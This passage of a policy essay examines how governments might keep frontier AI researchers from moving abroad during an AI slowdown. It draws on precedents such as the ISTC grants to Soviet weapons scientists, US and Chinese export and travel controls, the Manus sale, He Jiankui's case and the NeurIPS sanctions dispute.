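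Scientists with military experience proposed civilian projects, and the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) funded those it approved. In projects listed in the National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013), for example, a nuclear weapons institute in Sarov studied carbon in northern forests and a virology centre in Novosibirsk monitored bird flu. By the end of 2017, more than 76,000 scientists had received $569.4 million in grants, an average of about $7,500 each, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*.

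Russian institute directors told the National Research Council that the money helped their institutes survive the 1990s and join the international scientific community. Nobody knows how many scientists would have left without it. The National Academies also cautioned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage, and that the centre alone couldn't prevent determined espionage.

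Most of the scientists the centre funded still worked at weapons institutes, and the National Academies thought they might still be spending some of their time on weapons. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) argued that by supporting those institutes the centre had probably undone any good it did. A similar scheme for AI should therefore move researchers out of any organisation that could use them on frontier work, because paying for half of a researcher's time might subsidise frontier work in the other half.

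The centre also depended on the Russian government's consent. It moved to Kazakhstan in 2015, and Russia is no longer a member. A rival power might be equally reluctant to let foreigners pay its AI researchers.

### Ball and Gerber's survey of Russian scientists

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the best evidence on whether the grants worked. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

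Half of the scientists had received Western grants. According to the Wilson Center, 12% of these recipients would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had applied unsuccessfully or never applied. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones. Women, older scientists and people in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the others.

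The difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the grants made scientists more loyal, because Western funders didn't choose recipients at random. A scientist good enough to win a grant probably had better alternatives than working for North Korea, and some scientists may have applied because they already felt close to the West. The study also combined scientists who were refused grants with those who never applied, though it would have been useful to compare each group separately with the recipients.

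The survey had other weaknesses. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out many of the scientists who worried Western governments most. The US State Department's programme for the centre funded the survey to evaluate its own work. Scientists who said they would consider a job would also not necessarily take it.

If extra income were all that mattered, Russian grants should have helped too, unless they were much smaller. Perhaps Western grants helped partly because they offered contact with foreign colleagues and the prospect of a respectable career. If so, MIRI's placements should be in serious research groups that former AI developers would want to join.

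Most of the scientists surveyed supported controls on weapons researchers' rights to work abroad, so restrictions on AI researchers might also win some support within the profession. But *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper from the same survey, found that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic views and less likely to accept a duty to society. Support may therefore be weaker in AI, where many leading researchers are young.

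### Why AI researchers would cost more

The centre could help a Russian scientist for very little money. Its average grant of $7,500 was more than six years' pay for a scientist earning $100 a month, though salaries rose over the centre's lifetime. The same number of years' pay for an AI researcher earning $1 million a year would be more than $6 million. For 5,000 such researchers, the total would be over $30 billion, more than 50 times what the centre paid in grants.

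A treaty would reduce that cost. Once companies in member countries could no longer legally employ people to train frontier models, researchers with that skill would earn less there, and the coalition would only have to match what they could earn in other software work or abroad. Placing 5,000 of them at $300,000 a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

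The coalition would still be at a disadvantage in bidding. It can't tell which researchers are likely to defect, so it has to pay thousands of them, while a non-party state needs to recruit only a few. For the same $1.5 billion, that state could offer 50 people $30 million a year each.

Money would also be a weaker incentive than it was for Russian scientists in the 1990s, many of whom needed it to support their families. Frontier AI researchers who have sold shares are often already rich, and an ordinary research job wouldn't let them keep building powerful systems. Placements might keep most researchers in their home countries, but the most ambitious would be the hardest to satisfy.

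### Where banned research begins

The most practical objection to a research ban is that nobody has worked out which research it should cover. Scher's paper on verification leaves the question open, and the MIRI draft gives the technical body power to decide later.

The exemption for research on particular uses shows how hard this would be. Google's researchers first presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. Translation looks like a permitted application under the draft, yet the transformer was one of the most important advances in general AI. Safety research can also have uses beyond safety. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, and later helped turn language models into popular products.

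According to MIRI, the technical body could also change the definition of restricted research immediately if delay would endanger security, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council objected. That speed makes sense for a list of dangerous techniques but is alarming in a criminal law. A researcher could start an experiment legally and be committing a crime two days later. American courts strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to understand, and most legal systems forbid punishing someone for an act that was legal when they did it.

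Under a fairer rule suggested in one of Scher's proposals, high-risk researchers would register their plans in advance, and officials would check the plans for restricted work, probably with automated tools. Governments could then prosecute people for hiding a project or departing from an approved plan, but not for misjudging where their research might lead. Anyone who had described the work honestly and received approval would be safe from prosecution, even if the officials were wrong.

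### Free speech and the *Progressive* case

The duty not to teach or publish banned research would be hard to enforce in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", so the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

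US courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to ban the publication of dangerous technical information. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked it, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled.

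The case for secrecy would be weaker for AI research than for the hydrogen bomb. Only a few people ever needed to know how to build the bomb, whereas researchers have published much of their work on AI and millions of people use it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the government can still regulate it. A treaty wouldn't remove that protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that a treaty can't override the Constitution.

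A ban on experiments would be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers, since courts allow governments to regulate dangerous conduct more freely than speech. Governments could also refuse to fund banned research. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could begin with funding and publication. But if researchers could still publish untested ideas, those papers would reach states outside the treaty.

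The history of cryptography is discouraging for supporters of a ban. Until 1996 the US government controlled the export of encryption as if it were a weapon, and over the decades it placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. Knowledge of strong encryption spread anyway. If the controls had succeeded, they would have held back a technology that protects ordinary people and that online banking now depends on.

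### Harm to legitimate science

A broad ban could hold back the safety research that a pause is supposed to allow. Researchers learn how AI systems deceive people or resist control partly by training and testing capable models. If the ban stopped them from making better models, they would have to study old ones, whose faults may differ from those of the systems they worry about.

Scher and colleagues reply that alignment may take decades and that it would be reckless to build more capable systems in the hope that they will help solve it. That is a reasonable argument for a long pause, but a ban could still block useful safety research. If an experiment would clearly help safety and added little risk, controlled status would be better than a ban. The draft allows this, but the outcome would depend on how willing the technical body was to grant that status.

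Fear of prosecution would also affect people whose work is legal. A biologist who wanted a better model for predicting protein shapes might avoid a promising training method because it could also improve a chatbot. A large company could ask its lawyers whether the method was allowed, but a doctoral student would probably choose another subject. An agency that gave quick, binding answers about which research is legal would help.

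Scientists can sometimes restrain themselves without criminal law, as biologists showed at the Asilomar conference in 1975. They agreed on guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some of the most dangerous ones. The biologists had less to lose than AI researchers do now, because there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet. Voluntary rules also do nothing about people who refuse to follow them.

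Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the draft's powers to track researchers and monitor AI. They argue that the current path is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence, which could give them unrivalled power. This will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but the people a government might wrongly question or imprison under the treaty would be harmed immediately, whether or not that forecast was right. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews by foreign officials, which protects her from those officials but not from her own government. Giving her a lawyer and a right of appeal to an independent court would burden the coalition very little.

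## Controls on researchers and firms moving abroad

No treaty restricts AI researchers yet, so a government that wants to stop them from continuing their work abroad has to rely on its own laws. The United States and China both have laws that could help, but they adopted these laws to keep weapons and valuable technology from rivals, and most would need changes to support a slowdown.

### American controls on expertise

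Under US export law, an engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported it to China, and her employer may need a licence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover published research, or colleagues who are US citizens, green-card holders or refugees. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Deemed-export rules do little to support a slowdown now, because most knowledge of how to train a frontier model isn't on the government's control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration added to the list the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most powerful closed models. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule.

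The government could add training methods to the list of export-controlled technologies, but this would hurt American labs first. The labs employ many researchers from China and might need licences to discuss their own work with them. Any researchers they shut out would have a new reason to leave the country. When the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it spared chip companies this problem by exempting deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals within the United States) from the new licence requirement.

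The October 2022 rule also requires US persons (citizens, green-card holders and anyone physically in the United States) to get a licence before they support the making of advanced chips at factories in China. "Support" includes servicing a machine or arranging a shipment, even if the equipment contains no American technology.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American suppliers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, which reportedly asked its own American employees in core jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 US citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. At least one of them, Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, stayed on as chairman, and by 2025 the company was listing him as a Chinese citizen.

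The US-persons rule is probably the best existing model for a slowdown. The Commerce Department could forbid US persons from supporting training runs above a set size in any country without a similar limit. In May 2025 it warned that US persons might already need a licence to help train models for Chinese military intelligence.

But most of the engineers who left YMTC in 2022 worked for companies that ordered them home and had other work for them, whereas a researcher who has resigned from a slowed lab has no such employer. The rule also wouldn't cover many of the people most likely to go. A Chinese citizen on a work visa counts as a US person only while she is in the United States, so once she moves to Shanghai she can work on anything, provided she doesn't pass on controlled technology.

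Nuclear law is stricter. Anyone under US jurisdiction needs permission to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even indirectly, under the Energy Department's regulations on foreign nuclear assistance (10 CFR Part 810). The department has approved most civilian assistance to a list of friendly countries in advance, but work in other countries, including China, needs specific authorisation.

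In 2016 prosecutors used the law behind these regulations to charge Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer who had recruited US-based experts to help a Chinese state power company without the department's permission. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2017.

An AI version could use the same kind of list. Researchers could work freely in countries that kept the same limit on development and would need permission for frontier work anywhere else. Adopting the limit would give a country easier access to American experts, which might persuade a few governments to do so.

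### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have barred Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations, investing in Chinese AI, and exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there. According to press reports, the maximum penalties would have been 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for individuals, and a $100 million fine for companies. The bill appears not to have left committee.

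The bill would have been poorly suited to a slowdown. An American could have gone to prison for joint safety research with a Chinese university, although a slowdown involving both countries would need that kind of contact. The bill also would not have restricted a researcher who left a paused lab for an equally capable one in London or Abu Dhabi.

### China's limits on travel

In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

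The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, describes a stricter system. Some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg story from September, reports that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips.

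Both stories rely on unnamed sources, who couldn't say how many people the limits affect. The industry ministry didn't respond to Bloomberg either time, and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond in May. Articles such as Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* repeat Bloomberg's account, so they don't corroborate it. The reports are plausible because China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and state-company executives, but the details about DeepSeek's staff remain unconfirmed.

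A published regulation gives ministries a separate power to stop citizens from going abroad. Since 15 September 2026, they have been able to use it against a citizen who has broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can withhold this information if providing it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

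Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that the regulation sets no fixed length for these bans. They say officials can't stop someone from leaving merely because of her occupation or employer. If so, the regulation is not the legal basis for the approval system that Bloomberg described, which selects people for their importance. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore doubts that the wording will constrain officials much. He told AFP that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

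The power may soon apply to more AI work. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, developers would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or design if the model has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 operations, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. Open-source technology and published research would be exempt. Song and Guan advise companies to review the export rules before technical staff join a foreign competitor, and say that even a conversation might count as a transfer.

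A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would help ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That is a safety argument, but the draft controls only limit where Chinese technology goes, so Chinese labs could still develop it as fast as they can.

If China slowed its own labs, it could use its travel controls to keep their leading researchers from continuing the work abroad. The controls would not help an American slowdown, because they don't stop Chinese companies from hiring researchers who move there from the United States.

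### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus, a Chinese start-up, became famous in 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help. It then moved to Singapore, cut its staff in China to a technical core and stopped serving Chinese customers, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* says Manus wanted to avoid American rules restricting investment in Chinese AI. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, for a reported $2 billion.

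Chinese authorities investigated the sale and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, dates the reports of the chief executive's exit ban to March. On 27 April China's economic planning agency prohibited the sale and ordered the companies to reverse it.

Beijing gave Meta and Manus several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. By then Meta had built the technology into its systems, and Manus's investors had received their money. Before Beijing banned the deal, negotiators had discussed letting it stand if the founders left.

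Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In July, Tencent was negotiating to become Manus's largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*). Manus announced in August that it would separate from Meta and delete some user data (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*). It formally regained its independence on 1 September, with its founders still in charge. Hindustan Times reports that it has also promised to build products for the Chinese market.

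Moving the company to Singapore didn't protect it, because Beijing could still pressure the people involved. The founders were in China when officials sought them, and several former investors, including Tencent, were willing to help reverse the deal. Beijing would have had far less power over the founders if they had stayed abroad and had no family or investors in China.

The order came four months after the sale, so Meta's engineers had time to learn how Manus worked, and Beijing could not undo that by making Meta delete files and give up ownership. A government that wants to stop a lab from moving would therefore do better to require approval before the move, as China is starting to do. Under interim rules that took effect with the October proposal, a Chinese company must register before control of any listed technology passes to a foreign owner, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New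 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Manus was also unusually easy to move. Its agent ran largely on other companies' models, so it didn't need a huge computing cluster of its own. A frontier lab that moved abroad to avoid a slowdown would have to obtain tens of thousands of chips in its new country, and the United States could refuse to license their export.

Chinese founders have kept moving to Singapore since the Manus affair, though more discreetly. Hindustan Times reports that some companies now mix Chinese and foreign founders, and that other founders turn down state grants at home and start their companies in Singapore. The bosses of one small Singapore company, which does most of its engineering in Chengdu, think it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. Several recent arrivals gave the reported travel limits on relatives as a reason not to return.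 Similarly, enforceable non-competes in Michigan drove some of the most valuable inventors out of the state.

### Who is recruiting

Several governments already compete for foreign scientists, and none of them designed its offers with a slowdown in mind.

| Place | Offer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| China | K visa, since October 2025 | For young foreign science and technology graduates, with no employer needed |
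| United Arab Emirates | "Golden" visa | Ten years' residence for specialists, renewable |
| Saudi Arabia | Special-talent residency, since 2024 | Five years' residence for skilled professionals and researchers |
| European Union | "Choose Europe", since 2025 | €500 million over three years, mostly for academic research |
| United Kingdom | Global Talent Fund, since 2025 | £54 million over five years, for 60 to 80 researchers |

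China has recruited scientists abroad for two decades, most famously through the Thousand Talents programme. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming offered recruits signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000).

The European offers are small by frontier AI standards. Britain's whole fund is worth less than one of the $100 million pay packages that Meta reportedly offered in 2025, though those reports are disputed. The fund might attract professors who want stable jobs, but hardly anyone who wants to train frontier models.

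The Gulf states can make a more serious offer because they have money, cheap energy and a growing supply of chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. If Washington slowed American labs, it could also use these approvals as leverage, by refusing further chips to any Gulf company that hired researchers from those labs to train models above the American limit.

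### How far researchers have moved so far

Most Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2019. Of 100 Chinese researchers then at US organisations, 87 were still in the country in 2025 and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That is a loss of about 2% a year, during a period of hostile politics and rising Chinese salaries.

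More than 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, but the rate has fallen to about 83% for more recent graduates, according to SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The Hoover Institution found that DeepSeek's American-trained researchers who had spent longer in the United States were about as likely to return to China as the rest, though that sample includes only people who joined a Chinese company's projects.

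American policy already pushes some foreign researchers away. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many Chinese researchers have trouble getting visas, and that some avoid trips abroad because they might not be let back in. Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026) argues that openness to foreign talent is America's main advantage over China, and that recent restrictions have reduced it.

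### Why one country's slowdown helps another recruit

Researchers have mostly stayed in America because the best projects and the highest pay were there. A long American slowdown would take away some of both. Foreign governments would know which labs had slowed and could approach their staff all at once, before the researchers' knowledge became outdated. Those on work visas might be the easiest to hire, because losing an American job can force them to leave the country within weeks.

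If American labs under a slowdown employed 1,000 Chinese researchers, about 23 would leave the country in a year at the rate in the Carnegie data. If the slowdown raised the rate to 10%, about 100 would leave. If they all went to China, they would equal more than a quarter of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven papers. The 10% is only a guess, but it shows how a modest change in the rate could matter to the companies that hire these researchers.

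American export controls on chips would weaken a Chinese lab's incentive to hire these recruits, because a lab that is short of chips would gain less from them. Some incentive would remain, since the recruits would still know which experiments to skip.

If China slowed down and the United States didn't, American labs would have many Chinese researchers to recruit. Pay is already a weaker reason to stay at some Chinese companies. By late November, shares of MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading developers, had fallen 91% and 85% from their highs for the year, according to Hindustan Times. China could keep some researchers by refusing them permission to travel. The United States has no comparable system, and human-rights law makes one hard to justify.

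### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it isn't bound by Article 12.

A state may restrict the right to leave a country by law if this is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. A government that slowed AI development because it feared a catastrophe could plausibly invoke national security, but it would have to show that the restriction was necessary. That would be hard to show if it let any of its own labs continue the same work.

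In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she knows state secrets. A frontier AI researcher's knowledge of her employer's methods is a weaker reason to stop her. China's reported limits on travel by researchers' spouses and children would be even harder to defend, because most of these relatives know nothing worth protecting, and keeping them in the country mainly gives the researcher a reason to return.

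The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2006 in the case of Bartik, a Russian rocket engineer. Russia had refused him a passport for years after he left a secret job, although he wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court ruled against Russia, partly because he could have passed on secrets without going abroad. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI researchers, who can advise a foreign lab by video call and run its experiments from home.

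The United States once tried to hold a scientist in the country until his knowledge was out of date. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. He tried to go home to China, but the government kept him in the country under surveillance for five years. It let him go in 1955, during negotiations over American prisoners in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. His technical knowledge was probably less current after the delay, but he was still as able, and the way officials treated him had removed any reason he had to stay.

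Taiwan has tried a more limited control. In 2022, five years after Liang Mong-song joined SMIC, its legislature required people working on certain government-funded core technologies to get approval before visiting China. Going without approval carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $65,000 to $325,000). The rule leaves most engineers free to travel, but the people it covers need approval even to visit relatives in China.

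A ban on assisting foreign frontier AI projects is easier to justify than a travel ban. Researchers could still emigrate, visit family or take any other job abroad, and the ban would also cover remote work, which a travel ban would not. MIRI's proposal relies mainly on a ban on assistance and would discourage, but not prohibit, travel to non-party states.

American law already restricts the work that some former officials can do for foreign governments. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that they had provided hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence, though they had been free to live and work there. The following year Congress barred former intelligence officers from doing security work for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving their jobs.

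A ban on assisting AI development abroad can still be excessive. If it covered all AI work, a researcher who had moved for family reasons might be unable to work in her profession. The law should define the banned work by a measure such as the size of the training run, and should expire when the slowdown ends. The same limit should apply at home, because a government would be protecting its own industry if it punished people for joining a foreign lab while a domestic competitor did the same work legally.

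The ban would be hard to enforce against someone who never came back. The three operatives settled, and Ho was living in the United States when the authorities arrested him. But a researcher with no family or property in America could ignore an American indictment, and a citizen could change nationality, as Yin did. Officials could prevent this by stopping her at the airport, but only if they already knew what she intended to do. If they had evidence that she was leaving to join a forbidden project, they could ask a court to hold her passport while she contested the case. This would be far less intrusive than requiring every frontier researcher to get permission to travel.

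## Reputation and exclusion from the profession

A researcher who has settled abroad can ignore an American indictment, but she may still care what her old colleagues think. If they consider it shameful to join a lab that isn't slowing down, they can refuse to hire her, fund her, publish her papers or work with her. They can do this in any country without a court's permission.

Damage to reputation or exclusion from the profession works as a penalty only when most of the profession shares a norm, others can see when someone breaks it, and the people enforcing it control something the offender wants. The AI profession only partly meets these conditions. Changes of employer are easy to see because researchers often announce them, but outsiders can't see what a recruit works on at a closed lab. Researchers also disagree about the norm. Among OpenAI employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier"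 letter, one thought an indefinite ban might soon be needed and another opposed stopping, according to statements collected by thezvi.

Few outsiders control anything a frontier researcher needs. A university biologist depends on grants, journals and an ethics committee, whereas a frontier researcher gets her salary and compute from her new employer, which approves of her move. Nearly all other employers would have to shun her to do her much harm. If eight out of ten labs refuse to hire her, the remaining two can still bid against each other.

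### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited baby followed in 2019.

On the day the news spread, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy. Journals rejected his papers, and MIT Technology Review described Western scientists as furious. But the norm was less settled than the outcry suggested, since the leaders of a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong that week did not call for a moratorium.

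The norm also failed to stop He Jiankui beforehand. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and some of them objected, but none alerted the public. The norm may have restrained other people, though. The Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) quotes Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, as saying that "hundreds, if not thousands, of scientists could have conducted this experiment". If so, fear of disgrace was presumably part of what held the others back, but many countries also banned the procedure.

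His colleagues' disapproval is easy to confuse with the official penalties that followed.

| Penalty | Who imposed it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation and rejected papers | Scientists and journals | Many scientists still shun him |
| Dismissal in January 2019 | His university | A private college hired him in 2023, but later reports say he has no academic post |
| Lifetime bans from reproductive medicine and from applying for research funding | Government departments | He has relied on private donors |
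| Three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) | A court in Shenzhen | He left prison in April 2022 |
| Loss of his passport | The Chinese government, by his account | He still couldn't travel in January 2026 |

The court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence and found that he had forged ethical review documents. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The state also imposed lifetime bans, which *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019) attributes to health and science departments and Chemistry World reports alongside the verdict.

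Chemistry World also quotes Julian Hitchcock, a lawyer who specialises in genome editing, as saying that it had been unclear whether He Jiankui had broken any law, and that the verdict implied the court had wide discretion. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024). The scientists' condemnation therefore came before a clear law and probably helped to produce one.

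It is hard to say whether condemnation alone would have stopped him. He has never apologised for the experiment, and months before the announcement he had discussed a business offering gene editing to rich clients in China or Thailand. He dropped the plan after the authorities detained him, but the detention came within days of the outcry, so either could have been the cause.

### His return to research

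Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) reports that by 2023 he was working from a mostly empty shared office on the edge of Beijing. The next year he said that Chinese and American companies were funding him. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, he also said that some backers had offered to pay for him to continue his old work in countries with lax rules, and that he had declined. If that is true, some funders were willing to back him despite his disgrace, and he stayed in China partly by choice.

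Accounts of his current work contradict each other. Liberty Times' *滿血復活？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times interview, reports that he has resumed gene editing, using only mice, in a Beijing laboratory, and that a government-funded medical institute in Shenzhen recently offered him a job. WIRED's *BABY MAKER* also describes an independent lab in Beijing, but says he has not yet published any results. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society says he admitted having no lab there, despite having posted photos that suggested he did. The reports may describe different times, and most of the details come from him.

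Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known He Jiankui for years, thinks China now sees him as a potential asset, according to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*. Stigma may be unreliable in AI too, because a government that wants a technology badly enough may protect a scientist rejected by his peers. A researcher who can train frontier models would be far more useful to it than one who can edit embryos.

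An AI researcher's breach would also be harder to recognise. In November 2026 CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* covered another Chinese case, in which an investigation found that a girl had died the year before after experimental treatment for a condition that didn't threaten her life. Helping a lab move faster leaves no such victim to investigate, at least at first.

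### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists had more success with a voluntary limit in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference replaced most of it with guidelines in February 1975, and nobody is known to have broken it.

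It helped that few laboratories could do the work and that the delay lasted only months. The request also came from people who were giving something up, since Berg had already shelved an experiment of this kind. A long AI slowdown would lack the first two advantages, but it might have the third if leading researchers asked for it themselves.

The limits on recombinant DNA research were voluntary at first, but in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, made its grant recipients follow official guidelines. Four years later Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He had to give up his post as head of a division and lost some of his federal grants. Working abroad didn't protect him because his job and his funding were still in the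 United States. An AI researcher who takes a job with a foreign lab moves her whole career there, so her old colleagues have much less to withhold from her.

### Attempts to create a stigma in AI

AI researchers followed Asilomar's example in 2017, when they met at the same site and drew up 23 principles. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk endorsed the list, but it included no penalties.

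A boycott in April 2018 was more forceful. More than 50 AI researchers from around the world announced that they would stop working with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a research centre with an arms manufacturer. They feared that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. Within days KAIST's president promised that the university wouldn't develop weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott.

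This is probably the clearest case in AI of shunning that worked, but the circumstances were favourable. Many researchers already opposed autonomous weapons, and thousands signed a pledge that summer not to help develop them. A university needs outside collaborators more than a frontier lab does. KAIST also gave up little, since it said it had never intended to build such weapons.

Signatories of public statements about frontier AI have mostly asked companies or governments to act, while remaining free to take any job themselves. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had registered xAI that same month, and he soon recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4, so the company did not break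 the requested pause. But starting a new frontier lab did not fit the spirit of the letter, and this doesn't seem to have deterred his recruits.

Other campaigners have tried to make it harder for labs to hire. In 2024, after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, a writer on the LessWrong forum urged the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. The organisation kept advertising OpenAI's safety and security jobs, arguing that they could do good. The people most worried about AI often disagree about whether to work at the labs. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company agreed to their demands.

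No report seems to name an AI researcher whom colleagues have shunned for joining a faster lab. OpenAI even welcomed back several people who had left for Meta. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he criticised companies and not the colleagues who stayed.

### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

Conferences could exclude people who work for a lab that refuses to slow down. In 2026, an exclusion rule went badly at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, although the rule concerned US sanctions and not the pace of AI.

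In March the conference announced a policy that effectively barred companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from submitting papers, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Senior researchers resigned from their conference roles in protest, and the China Computer Federation urged people to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, then announced a boycott.

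NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. Its handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*, the corrected handbook links to a list of people and companies under US sanctions. NeurIPS says the policy now matches those of earlier years.

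CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). One researcher at a Chinese university said he was unsure whether to submit, partly because his co-authors worked for different institutions and had different priorities. The boycott was not complete, as the conference's website still listed organisers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group in the autumn.

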